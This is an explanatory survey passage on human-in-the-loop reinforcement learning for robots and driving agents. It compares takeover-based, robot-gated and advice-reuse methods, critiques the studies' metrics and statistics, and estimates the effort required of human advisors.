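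PVP draws half of every training batch from the takeovers, because brief lessons, such as how to accelerate from a standstill, would otherwise be far outnumbered by the agent's own steps. The agent also always takes its highest-valued action, because trainers found random actions tiring to monitor and correct. In a second driving simulator, adding random actions reduced the success rate from 73 to 20 per cent.

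### What robots have learned this way

RLIF learned two tasks on a real robot arm with a human operator. After 20 minutes of training, it inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95 per cent success rate.

HIL-SERL addressed harder tasks. Its operators first record 20 to 30 demonstrations and train a classifier that recognises success from camera images and supplies the reward. During training, the operator takes over with a three-dimensional mouse to correct the robot. The program stores these takeovers with the demonstrations and draws half of each training batch from that memory, so it reuses them more often than the robot's own steps.

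The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which received the same number of training attempts and about as many takeovers. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts without human help.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, HG-DAgger | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL / HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% | 4.8 / 8.3 |
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 hours | 100% | 95% | 4.2 / 7.2 |
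| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 100% | 41% | 8.8 / 20.3 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 100% | 79% | 13.6 / 16.1 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 100% | 2% | 7.2 / 9.1 |

HIL-SERL can become faster than the person teaching it because it discounts later rewards, while a policy trained by imitation keeps the person's pace. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, the same algorithm inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of attempts and never assembled the dashboard. Luo and colleagues reported the share of steps under human control rather than the number of takeovers. This share fell to 0 during training, and the takeovers also became shorter.

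Researchers have since applied takeovers to vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. People find some of these robots hard to steer. *ROVE* (2026) reports that takeovers on humanoid robots can be hesitant, inefficient or wrong, and that methods which treat them as expert examples can learn these faults. *BEE* (2026) observes that a person's corrections are consistent along some dimensions of movement and vary along others, so it keeps the policy close to the person only where the corrections are consistent. It succeeded in 91.2 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 per cent for two rival methods, and needed the smallest share of human control on all three real-robot tasks.

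Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, returned to the idea of rewarding human actions, but with a safeguard. Their program adds a bonus b to each takeover step and keeps two estimates of value:

Q_task(s, a) → r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_bonus(s, a) → r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows Q_bonus, so at B the agent tries changing lane. But the future term in both lines uses Q_task, which contains no bonus, so the mistake at A gains no value from the takeover that followed. As takeovers become rare, so do the bonuses, and the policy comes to depend mainly on the task's reward. In simulation and on real robots, success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than with competing methods.

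### Letting the robot call for help

Human-gated training requires someone to watch every step. In robot-gated training, the robot decides when to call the person, who can do something else in the meantime.

HG-DAgger learns a threshold that could be used to decide when to switch control between the person and the agent. It trains several networks and measures the agent's uncertainty by how much their proposed actions differ. It records this uncertainty each time the person takes over and sets the threshold to the average over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy had about one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started in situations below the threshold as when it started above it. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to evaluate the finished policy and suggested automatic switching for future work.

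#### Novelty and risk

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot call if either of two tests comes out high. Novelty is again the disagreement between several networks. Risk covers familiar situations that still go wrong, such as threading a ring over a peg:

risk = 1 − Q_goal(s, a)

Here Q_goal is the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal, discounted by how long it will take. The discount makes distant goals look risky. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk of 0.63.

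The person chooses a budget for calls, such as 1 per cent of steps. The robot then calls the person when its novelty or risk is higher than in 99 per cent of the states it has visited. With this budget, the two tests triggered calls at about 1.9 per cent of steps in simulation. The robot takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median. This stricter condition makes takeovers longer but means the person switches tasks less often.

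#### Learning when a person would step in

A fixed novelty test can keep calling in places where the agent already copes, or miss a familiar-looking danger. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, had the agent learn the expert's own criterion. Their method, AIM, begins with one or two human-gated attempts. It then trains a value that is high when the expert would probably step in, by reducing

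(Q_call(s, a_h) + 1)² + f × (Q_call(s, a_r) − 1)²

where a_r is the action the agent would take now, and f is 1 if that action differs noticeably from the expert's and 0 if it doesn't. At B, staying gets a value near 1 and changing lane gets one near −1, the reverse of PVP's labels. While the agent still wants to stay, it calls. Once it has learned to change lane, its own action has a low value and it has no reason to call. A second term spreads the values to earlier situations, so the agent can call before it reaches B. Without that term, AIM's success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82 to 57 per cent.

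The agent calls the person when the value is in the top 5 per cent of the values for its stored states. This threshold falls as the agent improves, so even a skilled agent will usually have some states above it.

#### Fewer takeovers, less watching, more driving

In the table, the person has to watch every step of human-gated training, but only the steps under their control in robot-gated training. Figures for the first two tasks are averages per successful training attempt. Those for the three robots cover a whole session of 350 steps, and those for driving cover all of training. The success column shows how well the trained agent did alone, except for the three-robot session, where it shows the number of completed tasks.

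| Test | Method | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Steps watched | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on a peg, simulated robot | HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 117 | 57% |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 44 | 73% |
| Routing a cable, real robot | HG-DAgger | 1.6 | 14 | 69 | 10 of 15 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 1.4 | 15 | 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Three simulated robots, 10 participants | HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 350 | 5.1 tasks |
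| | ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 179 | 9.2 tasks |
| Driving, program as expert | HG-DAgger | Not reported | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| | PVP | Not reported | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| | ThriftyDAgger | Not reported | 2,000 | 2,000 | 58% |
| | AIM | Not reported | 1,900 | 1,900 | 82% |

With one simulated robot, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger but had them control the robot for 42 per cent of the steps instead of 17. Both methods used the same total number of training steps, so ThriftyDAgger probably collected about twice as many human actions. Its higher success rate may be partly due to this extra data rather than to better-timed requests for help.

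The study with three robots gives stronger evidence for robot-gated training. Participants drove slightly less and completed more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger. They also found 33 pairs in a card-matching game between calls with ThriftyDAgger, but had no time for the game with HG-DAgger because they had to watch all three robots.

AIM's advantage depends on counting a step of watching the same as a step of driving. Under that rule, PVP used up its 2,000 steps after 2,000 steps of driving in total, while AIM's agent could drive for 7,700. PVP needed only 400 expert actions, about a fifth of AIM's number, so it would take less work if someone had to sit in the car anyway. No people took part in this test either. A program can take the wheel instantly, but a person who was looking elsewhere first has to work out what is happening. Peng and colleagues considered it dangerous to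 let the agent decide when to call for help if the trainer is sitting in the car.

*UniIntervene* (2026) replaces the person in the loop with a trained module that predicts whether continuing will succeed, determines when to interrupt the robot, and supplies the recovery movement.

### When a takeover gives the wrong lesson

#### Taking over late

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, over 24 training runs. The robot's current action was hardly worse in the states where people took over than in other states. People took over after several steps in which the robot had made no progress or lost ground. The mistake could therefore have come well before the takeover, but RLIF penalises only the last action.

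In the small maze, suppose the agent wrongly moves up at the junction and the person takes over when it reaches the third square of the side passage. RLIF penalises the move onto that square. Because the agent could have turned back from the second square without a penalty, moving up at the junction still has a value of 0. The agent may then learn to enter the passage and turn back before the third square. Spreading the penalty backwards, as TAMER does with ratings, would penalise the wrong turn at the junction, but also moves that were not mistakes.

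Late takeovers also distort imitation. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. An agent that copies the driver learns to brake hard instead of avoiding the situation. In the data, the agent's estimated progress is flat or falling for several steps before each late takeover, and the person's first movements are unusually large.

#### Taking over from habit or caution

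A nervous supervisor may take over at every bend, even when the agent would have managed alone. For RLIF, these takeovers resemble the random ones that Luo and colleagues simulated. In a task where a robot hand turned a pen, random timing reduced RLIF's average score from 78 to 35, below HG-DAgger's 54.

PVP labels a good action as bad when the person takes over unnecessarily. If the agent proposed exactly what the person then did, that action gets both labels, 1 and −1, which pull its value towards 0, so the agent learns little. For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly giving long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because the program then overestimates the value of the earlier states. The agent can't yet repeat what the person did from those states.

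This habit appears in the data when the person's actions mostly match the agent's proposals, or when the person still takes over often even though the agent does well alone. The success rate during training is misleading here because it includes attempts that the person rescued. Luo and colleagues made this point about HG-DAgger's training curves, which probably overstated how well the policy performed without help.

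People may also prefer another good solution. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the finished policies often differed from the corrections in the same state, for example by grasping an object from the other side. As with the arbiter's consensus check, disagreement alone doesn't show whether the person or the policy is wrong.

#### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

RLIF gives no reward for finishing the task, so a car that parks at the roadside gets the best possible total, 0, if nobody intervenes. The people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study intervened when the robot stalled, which would penalise a parked car, but a safety driver who reacts only to danger would not intervene.

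In the log, takeovers then become rare while attempts run out of time and the agent's success rate without help stays low. If the agent instead seeks takeovers, as in Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment, the log shows that the person is in control almost all the time and that the agent's proposals at the moment of takeover don't improve. HIL-SERL's separate task reward gives an idle robot nothing, but its classifier can make mistakes too, so a robot could learn to stop in a position that only looks like success.

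## Reusing each piece of advice

When a person takes control of the agent, the program can store every step and train on it many times. But most systems discard a piece of advice shortly after using it, as Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, so the advisor has to repeat it whenever the agent returns to the same state. At the junction in the small maze, the person says "right" about six times before the agent first leaves, and the advice still hasn't changed the Q-values because no move has earned a reward yet.

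The agent can reuse a piece of advice by following it for several steps, storing it for when the same state recurs, or applying it in similar states. Any of these methods can also prolong the effect of wrong advice.

### Following a hint for several steps

Krening and Feigh (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, treat advice as a push. An object keeps moving after a push until friction stops it, and their agent keeps going right after the hint "right" until a set number of steps has passed or the person says something else. The lower the friction, the longer the agent follows the hint. The designer sets this number of steps, S, from the pace of the task:

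S = Δt × U

Here Δt is the number of seconds the person should have between hints, and U is the number of steps the agent takes per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with a Δt of 2 to 8 seconds. If the agent takes two steps per second and the person should give a hint every three seconds, S is 6.

In the small maze, an S of 3 reduces the ten hints for the whole route to four: "down", "right", "up" and "left".

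When the agent follows a hint in a new state, it also stores the hint for that state. If it returns to that state, it takes the stored action again, unless the person has given a newer hint there. In Krening and Feigh's experiments, the agent always obeyed stored hints, so it used its learned policy only in states without advice. This lets people decide how the agent does the task, even if another way would earn more reward.

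The method was tested in a game in which the agent has to find an injured person and take him to the exit of a building with a radiation leak. With S at 5, a simulated advisor only had to say "down" and "right" for the agent to finish in 10 steps on every attempt, including the first. With four hints, the agent took a 12-step route that avoided the radiation, for a reward of 100 instead of 102.

Following hints for longer did not always help. When the simulated advisor checked for advice at 20 per cent of steps, an agent with S at 5 did better at first than one with S at 1, but later earned less. It had kept following some hints until it hit a wall, stored them for that position, and then kept pushing against the wall. The same thing would happen in the small maze if the person said "down" at the start and then nothing at the bottom left corner. Krening and Feigh blame the simulated advisor,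 because a person who saw the agent pushing against a wall would quickly correct it, but a person could do this only if they were still watching.

The Newtonian agent learned faster with the advisor set to 20 per cent than Griffith and colleagues' Advise did with the advisor set to 98 per cent. Advise received ratings of whether each move matched the hint, and these ratings usually contain less information than the hint itself. Twenty-four people without machine learning expertise then trained both agents by voice. They gave each agent about the same amount of input, but the Newtonian agent took less time to train, earned more reward and was less frustrating to work with.

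### Places that look the same

Following a hint for several steps can also help an agent that can't tell where it is. In a long corridor, for example, different points look much the same but may require different actions. Frazier and Riedl built a 20×20 Minecraft map with this problem. It had high walls around the edge, a corridor between hedges in the middle, and a few landmarks, including three coloured buildings. The agent had to reach a character on the far side, and could walk forward or turn left, right or around. It lost half a point for each action, and earned 15,000 points for reaching the character and 1,500 each for entering and leaving the corridor.

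Frazier and Riedl compared two agents with the same deep Q-network, which took in the last 50 frames of the game. The Feedback Arbitration agent used advice one action at a time. The Newtonian agent received a compass direction, turned to face it, and then walked forward for two steps. They call this setting a friction of 2, although a higher number makes the advice last longer, which is the reverse of friction in the original metaphor.

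#### When the agent listened

Both agents used only the original arbiter's confidence check, with the fixed cut-off of 0.25. Under Lin and colleagues' formula, the agent would follow its network only when the loss was below about 0.25 per cent of the highest loss so far, and would otherwise use any available advice.

The formula that Frazier and Riedl print gives no usable result. It divides the current loss by the highest loss, subtracts 1 and takes the square root. The ratio is at most 1, so this is the square root of a negative number, or of 0 when the two losses are equal. The next step is a logarithm, which is undefined at 0. The 1 probably belongs outside the root, as in the original formula.

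They also changed the formula to use the smallest loss among the four actions. One accurate prediction is therefore enough for the agent to rely on its network, even if its estimates for the other three actions are poor.

#### What happened on the map

A simulated advisor gave advice at 5 or 1 per cent of steps and was 100 or 50 per cent accurate. Each agent trained for at least 250 attempts in each of the four combinations, and Frazier and Riedl repeated this in at least five sessions per method. An attempt ended after 1,000 actions if the agent had not reached the character. The limit was 1,500 for an agent without advice because it had struggled with 1,000.

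Both advised agents still learned much faster than the one without advice, and the Newtonian agent learned fastest. More frequent and more accurate advice helped both. The Newtonian agent was clearly ahead when the advice was frequent and always right.

Even the less accurate advice was better than none. Its accuracy of 50 per cent is well above the 25 per cent expected from choosing among four directions at random. The true figure may have been higher, because Frazier and Riedl describe the inaccurate advisor as giving random advice part of the time. If half the hints were random and the rest were correct, a quarter of the random hints would also be right by chance, for an overall accuracy of 62.5 per cent.

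Maps of where the agents spent their time suggest why the Newtonian agent did better. The agent without advice stayed mostly near the start and in the first half of the corridor, often following the walls. The Feedback Arbitration agent moved similarly, although it did learn the task. The Newtonian agent moved through the corridor more evenly and spent more of its training near the goal. Frazier and Riedl suggest that the Feedback Arbitration agent became confident in its network while following the walls and therefore used less advice. If so, this is another case in which the loss was low even though the policy was bad.

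The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from making advice last. One compass direction could determine a turn and two steps forward, so the Newtonian agent may have received up to three useful actions from each direction. In a fairer test, the other agent would receive the same compass directions but walk forward only once for each.

The amount of advice is also unclear. When advice was frequent, the Newtonian agent used an average of 73 pieces per attempt and the other agent used 76, but advice on 5 per cent of 1,000 actions would be only 50 pieces. Across all four combinations, the Newtonian agent averaged 57 pieces and the other agent 42. If each combination counts equally, the Newtonian agent used about 41 pieces per attempt when advice was rare, but advice on 1 per cent of 1,000 actions would be only 10. The counts may include repeated uses of the same hint, which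 would make them a poor measure of how often the advisor gave advice.

After training the Newtonian agent, Frazier and Riedl rotated the map by 90 degrees and continued training. The agent learned the rotated map in fewer than 40 attempts, so at least part of what its network had learned was still useful. They report no such test for the other two agents.

### Storing a hint for the same state

Following a hint for a few steps doesn't help when the agent returns to the junction much later. To reuse the hint, the program has to store it with the state and decide how often to follow it.

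Suppose the person gives advice only once in the small maze, on the agent's first visit to the junction, and the agent follows it immediately. The agent otherwise moves at random. The table shows the average number of moves it takes to exit the maze for the first time under three rules for later visits to the junction.

| Later visits to the junction | Correct hint ("right") | Wrong hint ("up") |
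|---|---|---|
| The agent moves at random | 301 | 361 |
| The agent obeys the stored hint 80 per cent of the time | 117 | 2,377 |
| The agent always obeys the stored hint | 106 | It never leaves |

Without a hint, the agent takes 340 moves on average. Obeying a correct stored hint 80 per cent of the time is almost as good as always obeying it. If the hint is wrong, ignoring it the other 20 per cent of the time lets the agent escape eventually, though it takes about seven times as long as it would without advice.

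#### A chance that falls over time

Bignold and colleagues use probabilistic policy reuse, a technique that Fernández and Veloso introduced in 2006. The agent always follows a new hint. When it returns to the state where it received the hint, it follows the stored hint with a probability that starts at 80 per cent and falls by 5 per cent after each attempt at the task. Otherwise, it uses its normal mix of learned policy and exploration.

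They don't specify whether the 5 per cent fall is relative or in percentage points. If each attempt keeps 95 per cent of the previous probability, it is 48 per cent after 10 attempts, 29 per cent after 20 and 6 per cent after 50. An agent that received a hint on the first attempt and then passed through that state once per attempt would use the hint about 16 more times. If the fall is 5 percentage points, the probability reaches 0 after 16 attempts and the agent would use the hint about 7 more times. Either way, the agent comes to rely on its Q-values, which by then should include what it learned from the advised actions.

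Bignold and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, dividing the car's position and velocity into 20 ranges each, which makes 400 states. One of their simulated advisors was "realistic", with its accuracy and frequency taken from an earlier trial with people. It gave advice at 47 per cent of steps, and 95 per cent of that advice was correct.

An agent that always obeyed this advisor's stored hints did well for a few attempts and then got worse. As wrong hints accumulated, the car could no longer build up enough speed to climb the hill. An agent that reused each hint with a falling probability did better than both this agent and one without advice. It received about 255 hints per run, of which about 13 would be wrong at the advisor's error rate.

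#### How many hints it saved

The next table compares agents that discarded each hint after use with agents that stored it, averaged over 100 runs each.

| Simulated advisor | Hints per run, discarded | Hints per run, stored | Effect of storing on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always speaks, always right | 54,083 | 253 | About the same |
| Realistic | 134,590 | 255 | Much faster |
| Speaks at 24% of steps, right 47% of the time | 193,170 | 63 | Worse |

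The large reduction is partly due to the set-up. Once an agent had stored a hint for a state, the advisor could not give another for that state, which limited the total to 400. The advisor for the other agents kept repeating its advice until the end of the run, and a person would not do this 134,590 times. One hint per state was still enough for the agent with the realistic advisor to learn almost immediately, which is the more useful finding.

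The same restriction stopped the advisor from correcting a mistake. Krening and Feigh let new advice replace old advice, which is safer when the advisor notices errors. An advisor who is wrong half the time would still do more harm if the program stored the advice than if it discarded it.

Bignold and colleagues also stored ratings. The ratings from their realistic advisor were right only 48 per cent of the time, but the agent that reused them learned faster than one without advice. If good and bad ratings were equally likely to be wrong, they contained almost no information about the right action, and the improvement probably came from something else, such as the extra reward making the agent explore differently.

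### One rule for many states

A stored hint still covers only one state, so Bignold and colleagues let the advisor add the condition under which it applies, as in "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right".

A person rarely thinks of every exception in advance, so the program collects rules with a method called ripple-down rules. When the advisor disagrees with the action a rule suggests, the program shows them the current state next to the state the rule was made for. The advisor names a difference between the two states and gives the right action, without needing to know the other rules. The program then adds this as an exception to the old rule.

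In the small maze, the rule "if the way to the right is open, go right" fails on the first square of the side passage. When the agent is about to go right there, the person compares this square with the one where they gave the rule and adds "except if the way down is also open, then go down". With these two rules, the agent moves correctly on three squares of the bottom row and turns back when it enters the side passage. Without rules, the person would have to give a separate hint for each of these four squares.

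In Mountain Car, an agent given two rules, to push right if the car is moving right and to push left otherwise, learned about as well as one given 254 separate hints. In a driving simulation with 11,520 combinations of state and action, an agent given two rules for steering away from obstacles did about as well as one given 232 hints, and both did better than an agent without advice. These rules concerned only collisions, but the reward also depended on speed, so the agent had to learn when to ignore them.

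Rules that covered too little of the task could do harm. When the advisor's rules applied only around the bottom of the valley in Mountain Car, the agent learned a worse policy than an agent without advice. The agent that received separate hints for the same states also did worse. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the probability of reusing advice fell too slowly, so the agents kept following it after it had stopped helping.

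The simulated advisors already had correct rules, and nobody measured how long a person would need to think of them. In Mountain Car, a rule could take 127 times as long as a hint before rules lost their advantage. If a hint takes one second, that allows about two minutes per rule, which seems achievable for a rule about speed and direction. Writing rules would be much harder for a task in which the agent sees only images.

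### Grouping similar states

Images and precise sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so advice stored for a single state may never be used again. *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2023) groups similar states into clusters and stores advice for the whole cluster. The paper calls this broad-persistent advising.

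Their program uses k-means, a standard method that places k centre points among the recorded states and assigns each state to the nearest one. It chooses the value of k beyond which adding another cluster no longer brings the states much closer to their centres. This gave three clusters for Cart-Pole, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, and four for a simulated household robot whose input is a 64×64 colour image of its surroundings from above.

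With only three clusters and two possible actions, the memory for Cart-Pole can hold just eight different sets of advice if each cluster stores one action. K-means also groups states by how close their numbers are, not by whether they need the same action, so a cluster may include poles that lean slightly left and poles that lean slightly right, which need opposite pushes.

Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) acknowledge this problem in an earlier version of the work, *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*. They write that using such a small number of clusters suits an agent that remembers advice for only a few steps, and that keeping advice longer would make the reused actions less accurate. They therefore reduce the 80 per cent probability by 5 per cent with each step instead of each attempt. If a step is a single move and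 the reduction is 5 per cent of the current probability, the probability is about 6 per cent after 50 moves, while an average attempt at Cart-Pole lasted more than 180. Their pseudocode has a different rule: the agent uses stored advice whenever it would otherwise have taken a random action.

Nguyen and colleagues took the realistic advisor's accuracy and frequency from the Mountain Car tests. In Cart-Pole, reusing advice raised the average reward from 178.9 to 183.65, a gain of less than 3 per cent. In the robot task, it raised the average from 451 to 616, a gain of 37 per cent. Cart-Pole has only two actions, so an advisor who is right 47 per cent of the time is slightly less accurate than a coin toss. Agents with this advisor did worse than the agent without advice, whether or not they reused the advice.

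Reuse did not reduce the advisor's work in these tests. With or without reuse, the advisor gave advice at about 47 per cent of steps, or roughly 41,000 times in Cart-Pole. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the agent could use its memory instead of consulting the advisor, but only once it groups states accurately enough.

### Learning which situations are alike

Liang and Cruz replace the clusters with an encoder, a neural network that turns the last 16 states into a list of numbers. They train it on the behaviour of a teacher, a network that has already learned the task. During training, a second component predicts the teacher's action from the encoder's numbers, so situations in which the teacher acts similarly tend to get similar numbers. The program then discards this component and keeps the encoder unchanged.

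When the teacher gives the learning agent a hint, the program stores it with the encoder's numbers for that situation. Later, if no new hint arrives, the program chooses an action as follows:

1. It compares the current numbers with all the stored ones and keeps those above a similarity threshold. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The threshold was 0.95 in Cart-Pole, which allows an angle of about 18 degrees.
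2. It takes the five most similar memories. If the actions are separate choices, it picks the most common one. If they are quantities, it takes the average.
3. It checks whether the five agree well enough. In Cart-Pole, at least three of them must suggest the same action.
4. If they do, the agent may take that action. The probability starts at 80 per cent and falls more slowly than in the original method.

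#### Counting the reuses

Liang and Cruz tested this on Cart-Pole, on a pendulum that the agent balances with pushes of varying strength, and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Ant's state consists of 105 numbers, and each action sets the force on eight joints. In a harder version, the agent could not observe the speed of the robot's body. Liang and Cruz tried two types of encoder, LSTM and Mamba, both networks for processing sequences. The table shows how often the agent reused a stored hint.

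| How the program finds a stored hint | Cart-Pole | Pendulum | Ant | Ant, speed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same state | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same cluster | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| LSTM encoder | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Mamba encoder | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

The first row shows that storing hints for exact states is useless in tasks like these. The other rows are harder to interpret, because a high count only means that the program found something to reuse. In Ant, the clusters produced the most reuses, but k-means had divided the robot's situations into just two groups. The agents with encoders reused fewer hints in Ant but still improved faster early in training.

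The difference in Cart-Pole comes partly from how the two versions decide when to reuse advice, not only from better matching. In the encoder version, the probability of reuse falls more slowly. The cluster version follows the original pseudocode in this task, so it can only replace random actions, which become rarer during training. To compare the two ways of finding similar situations, both versions would need the same rule for when to reuse advice.

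#### What the encoder already knew

The encoder agents learned fastest early in training in Cart-Pole and Ant, and their advantage was especially large when the robot's speed was hidden. But the encoder had learned from the teacher's actions before the agent started, and the other methods had no such training. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that this extra information may explain part of the improvement.

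The discarded part of the network could already predict what the teacher would do. Comparing the method with an agent that follows those predictions whenever the teacher gives no advice would show whether storing and retrieving advice improves performance.

Liang and Cruz also found that the teacher's actions in two situations tended to be closer when the encoder's numbers for those situations were more similar. The rank correlation between similarity and the distance between actions ranged from −0.82 to −0.99 across the tasks. This confirms that the encoder learned what it was trained to learn, but not that it would group situations as a human advisor does.

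No people took part in the tests, and the teacher advised on half of all steps, which a person could hardly do for a robot with eight joints. A person would also have to supply enough recorded actions to train the encoder before the agent could reuse any advice, and with that many recordings, the designer might instead train the agent to imitate them directly. Reuse should be most valuable when advice is rare, but all the tests gave advice at the same frequency.

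#### When old advice gets in the way

In the pendulum task, the encoder agents improved quickly but earned less reward in later attempts. Liang and Cruz attribute the decline to averaging stored actions that no longer suited the situation. An average of five roughly correct pushes may help an untrained agent that would otherwise push at random, but an agent that can already balance the pendulum needs a more exact push.

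They found the same trade-off when they varied the similarity threshold in Ant. A lower threshold let the agent reuse more hints and improved its early results, but it also let in unsuitable advice, which later kept the agent from settling on a good policy. Requiring the five memories to agree more closely greatly reduced the number of reuses and led to worse training. Small changes in either the similarity or the agreement threshold could greatly change the number of reuses, so a designer would have to tune both for each task.

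Liang and Cruz suggest combining fewer memories as training goes on, or lowering the probability of reuse faster. Either schedule would phase out good and bad advice at the same rate. The program could instead record the reward that follows each reused piece of advice, much as Wang and Taylor's DRoP does for demonstrations, and stop reusing any that does worse than the learned policy.

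## Counting what the advice costs the person

The number of hints an agent receives doesn't measure much of the advisor's work. Someone who gives ten hints in an hour may have watched the agent the whole time, or may have answered ten messages between other tasks. To compare two methods fairly, researchers need to record several measures of the advisor's effort separately.

| Cost | What to record |
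|---|---|
| Answers | How many hints, ratings or corrections the person gives |
| Judgements per answer | How many decisions the person makes to give one answer |
| Answering time | How long the person takes to consider the situation and respond |
| Watching time | How long the person has to follow what the agent is doing, including when they say nothing |
| Interruptions | How often the person has to leave another activity |
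| Mental effort | How hard the person has to think and concentrate |
| Frustration | How much working with the agent annoys the person |

A program can log the answers, times and interruptions, but only the person can report effort and frustration. Reducing one burden may increase another. ThriftyDAgger, for example, interrupted the supervisor of a single simulated robot less often than HG-DAgger did, but the supervisor had to control the robot for longer.

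### One training run in hours

Frazier and Riedl's Minecraft test allows a rough estimate of how long a person would spend giving advice. A training run had 250 attempts of up to 1,000 steps each, and a simulated advisor gave advice at 5 or 1 per cent of steps. A person in its place would give at most 12,500 suggestions at 5 per cent, or 2,500 at 1 per cent. Assuming three seconds per suggestion, that would take 10.4 hours or about two hours, respectively. The true totals would be lower because an attempt ends early when the agent reaches its goal.

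Watching the agent takes much longer than advising it. Suppose the agent takes two steps per second and pauses while the person answers. Its 250,000 steps then last 34.7 hours, however rarely the person gives advice. If the agent calls the person when it needs advice, they don't have to watch, but they need time to work out what is happening. The last row of the table includes an assumed ten seconds for this.

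| Cost of one training run | Advice at 5% of steps | Advice at 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| Judgements, if the person marks each of four actions as good or bad | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Answering only | 10.4 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Watching and answering | 45.1 hours | 36.8 hours |
| Catching up and answering when called | 45.1 hours | 9.0 hours |

Cutting the advice from 5 to 1 per cent of steps removes 80 per cent of the suggestions, but it reduces the hours spent by a person who has to watch the agent by only 18 per cent. A paper that reports only the number of suggestions would overstate how much the change reduces the person's time.

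Calling the person saves no time when the agent asks for advice on 5 per cent of steps. It then asks once every 20 steps, or every ten seconds of movement, which is exactly how long the person needs to catch up. Calls save time only when the gaps between them are longer than that. Asking about five connected states in a row also helps, because the person has to catch up only once per group, and this reduces the 45.1 hours to 17.4.

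The number of judgements matters because some interfaces, such as Lin and colleagues' Action Advisor, require the person to judge every possible action to produce one hint. Even at one second per judgement, 50,000 judgements take 13.9 hours. With seven actions instead of four, the same number of hints would require 87,500 judgements.

These figures cover a single run. Frazier and Riedl compared two methods at two levels of accuracy and two frequencies, with five sessions each. If people had given the advice, just giving the answers would have taken them about 250 hours. Frazier and Riedl used a program instead, partly because the sample was large.

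### Advice given and advice used

When advice was frequent, the two agents in that comparison used 73 and 76 pieces of advice per attempt, more than the expected 50. At 73 per attempt, 250 attempts use 18,250 pieces. Giving that much advice would take a person 15.2 hours at three seconds each, compared with 10.4 hours for the expected 12,500.

Frazier and Riedl don't explain the difference, but their program kept suggestions in a queue for some time, so an agent might have used the same suggestion more than once. If so, the number of uses overstates the person's work.

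The number of times the agent uses advice can also understate the advisor's work. The simulated advisor gave suggestions at the set rate, but the agent used them only when its confidence was low. A person would have spent time on suggestions that the agent then ignored. Using less advice saves the person effort only if the agent signals in advance that it doesn't need any.

A paper should say whether it counts the requests the agent made, the suggestions the advisor gave, the suggestions the agent followed, or repeated uses of the same suggestion.

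### Do people prefer to rate or to suggest?

The account above assumes that every answer takes the same time and that people are equally willing to give any kind of advice. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested how people's behaviour changes with the kind of advice they give. They asked 20 university students with no experience of machine learning to help an agent with Mountain Car. Ten students rated the agent's last action as correct or incorrect, and the other ten suggested pushing left or right.

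All the students had a five-minute introduction that included the best strategy. They then had half a second per step to press a key, although they could change this time. Each student took part in one session, which ended when they thought the agent had learned the task or when they were tired of helping.

The suggestions were about twice as accurate as the ratings. Students who made suggestions also helped at more than twice as many steps as students who gave ratings, and at almost twice the share of steps. In the tests of stored advice, the simulated "realistic" advisors' suggestions were also about twice as accurate as their ratings.

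The evidence is strongest for the difference in accuracy, which was 14.6 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation even with so few people. The difference in the number of steps had a p-value of 0.037, so a gap at least this large would appear in about 4 per cent of such experiments if the two groups didn't really differ. The p-value for the difference in the share of steps was 0.11.

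Bignold and colleagues called all three differences significant, using a threshold of 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05 because they had few participants. But 0.1146 is the p-value they found when comparing how well the agent seemed to follow advice, so they may have chosen the threshold after seeing the results. At 0.05, neither that difference nor the difference in the share of steps would be significant.

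Students who helped at more steps weren't necessarily more willing to help. A session could end because the student was satisfied or because they were tired of helping, and the number of steps doesn't show which. Most students in both groups said they were happy with the time they had spent.

#### Why the ratings were so poor

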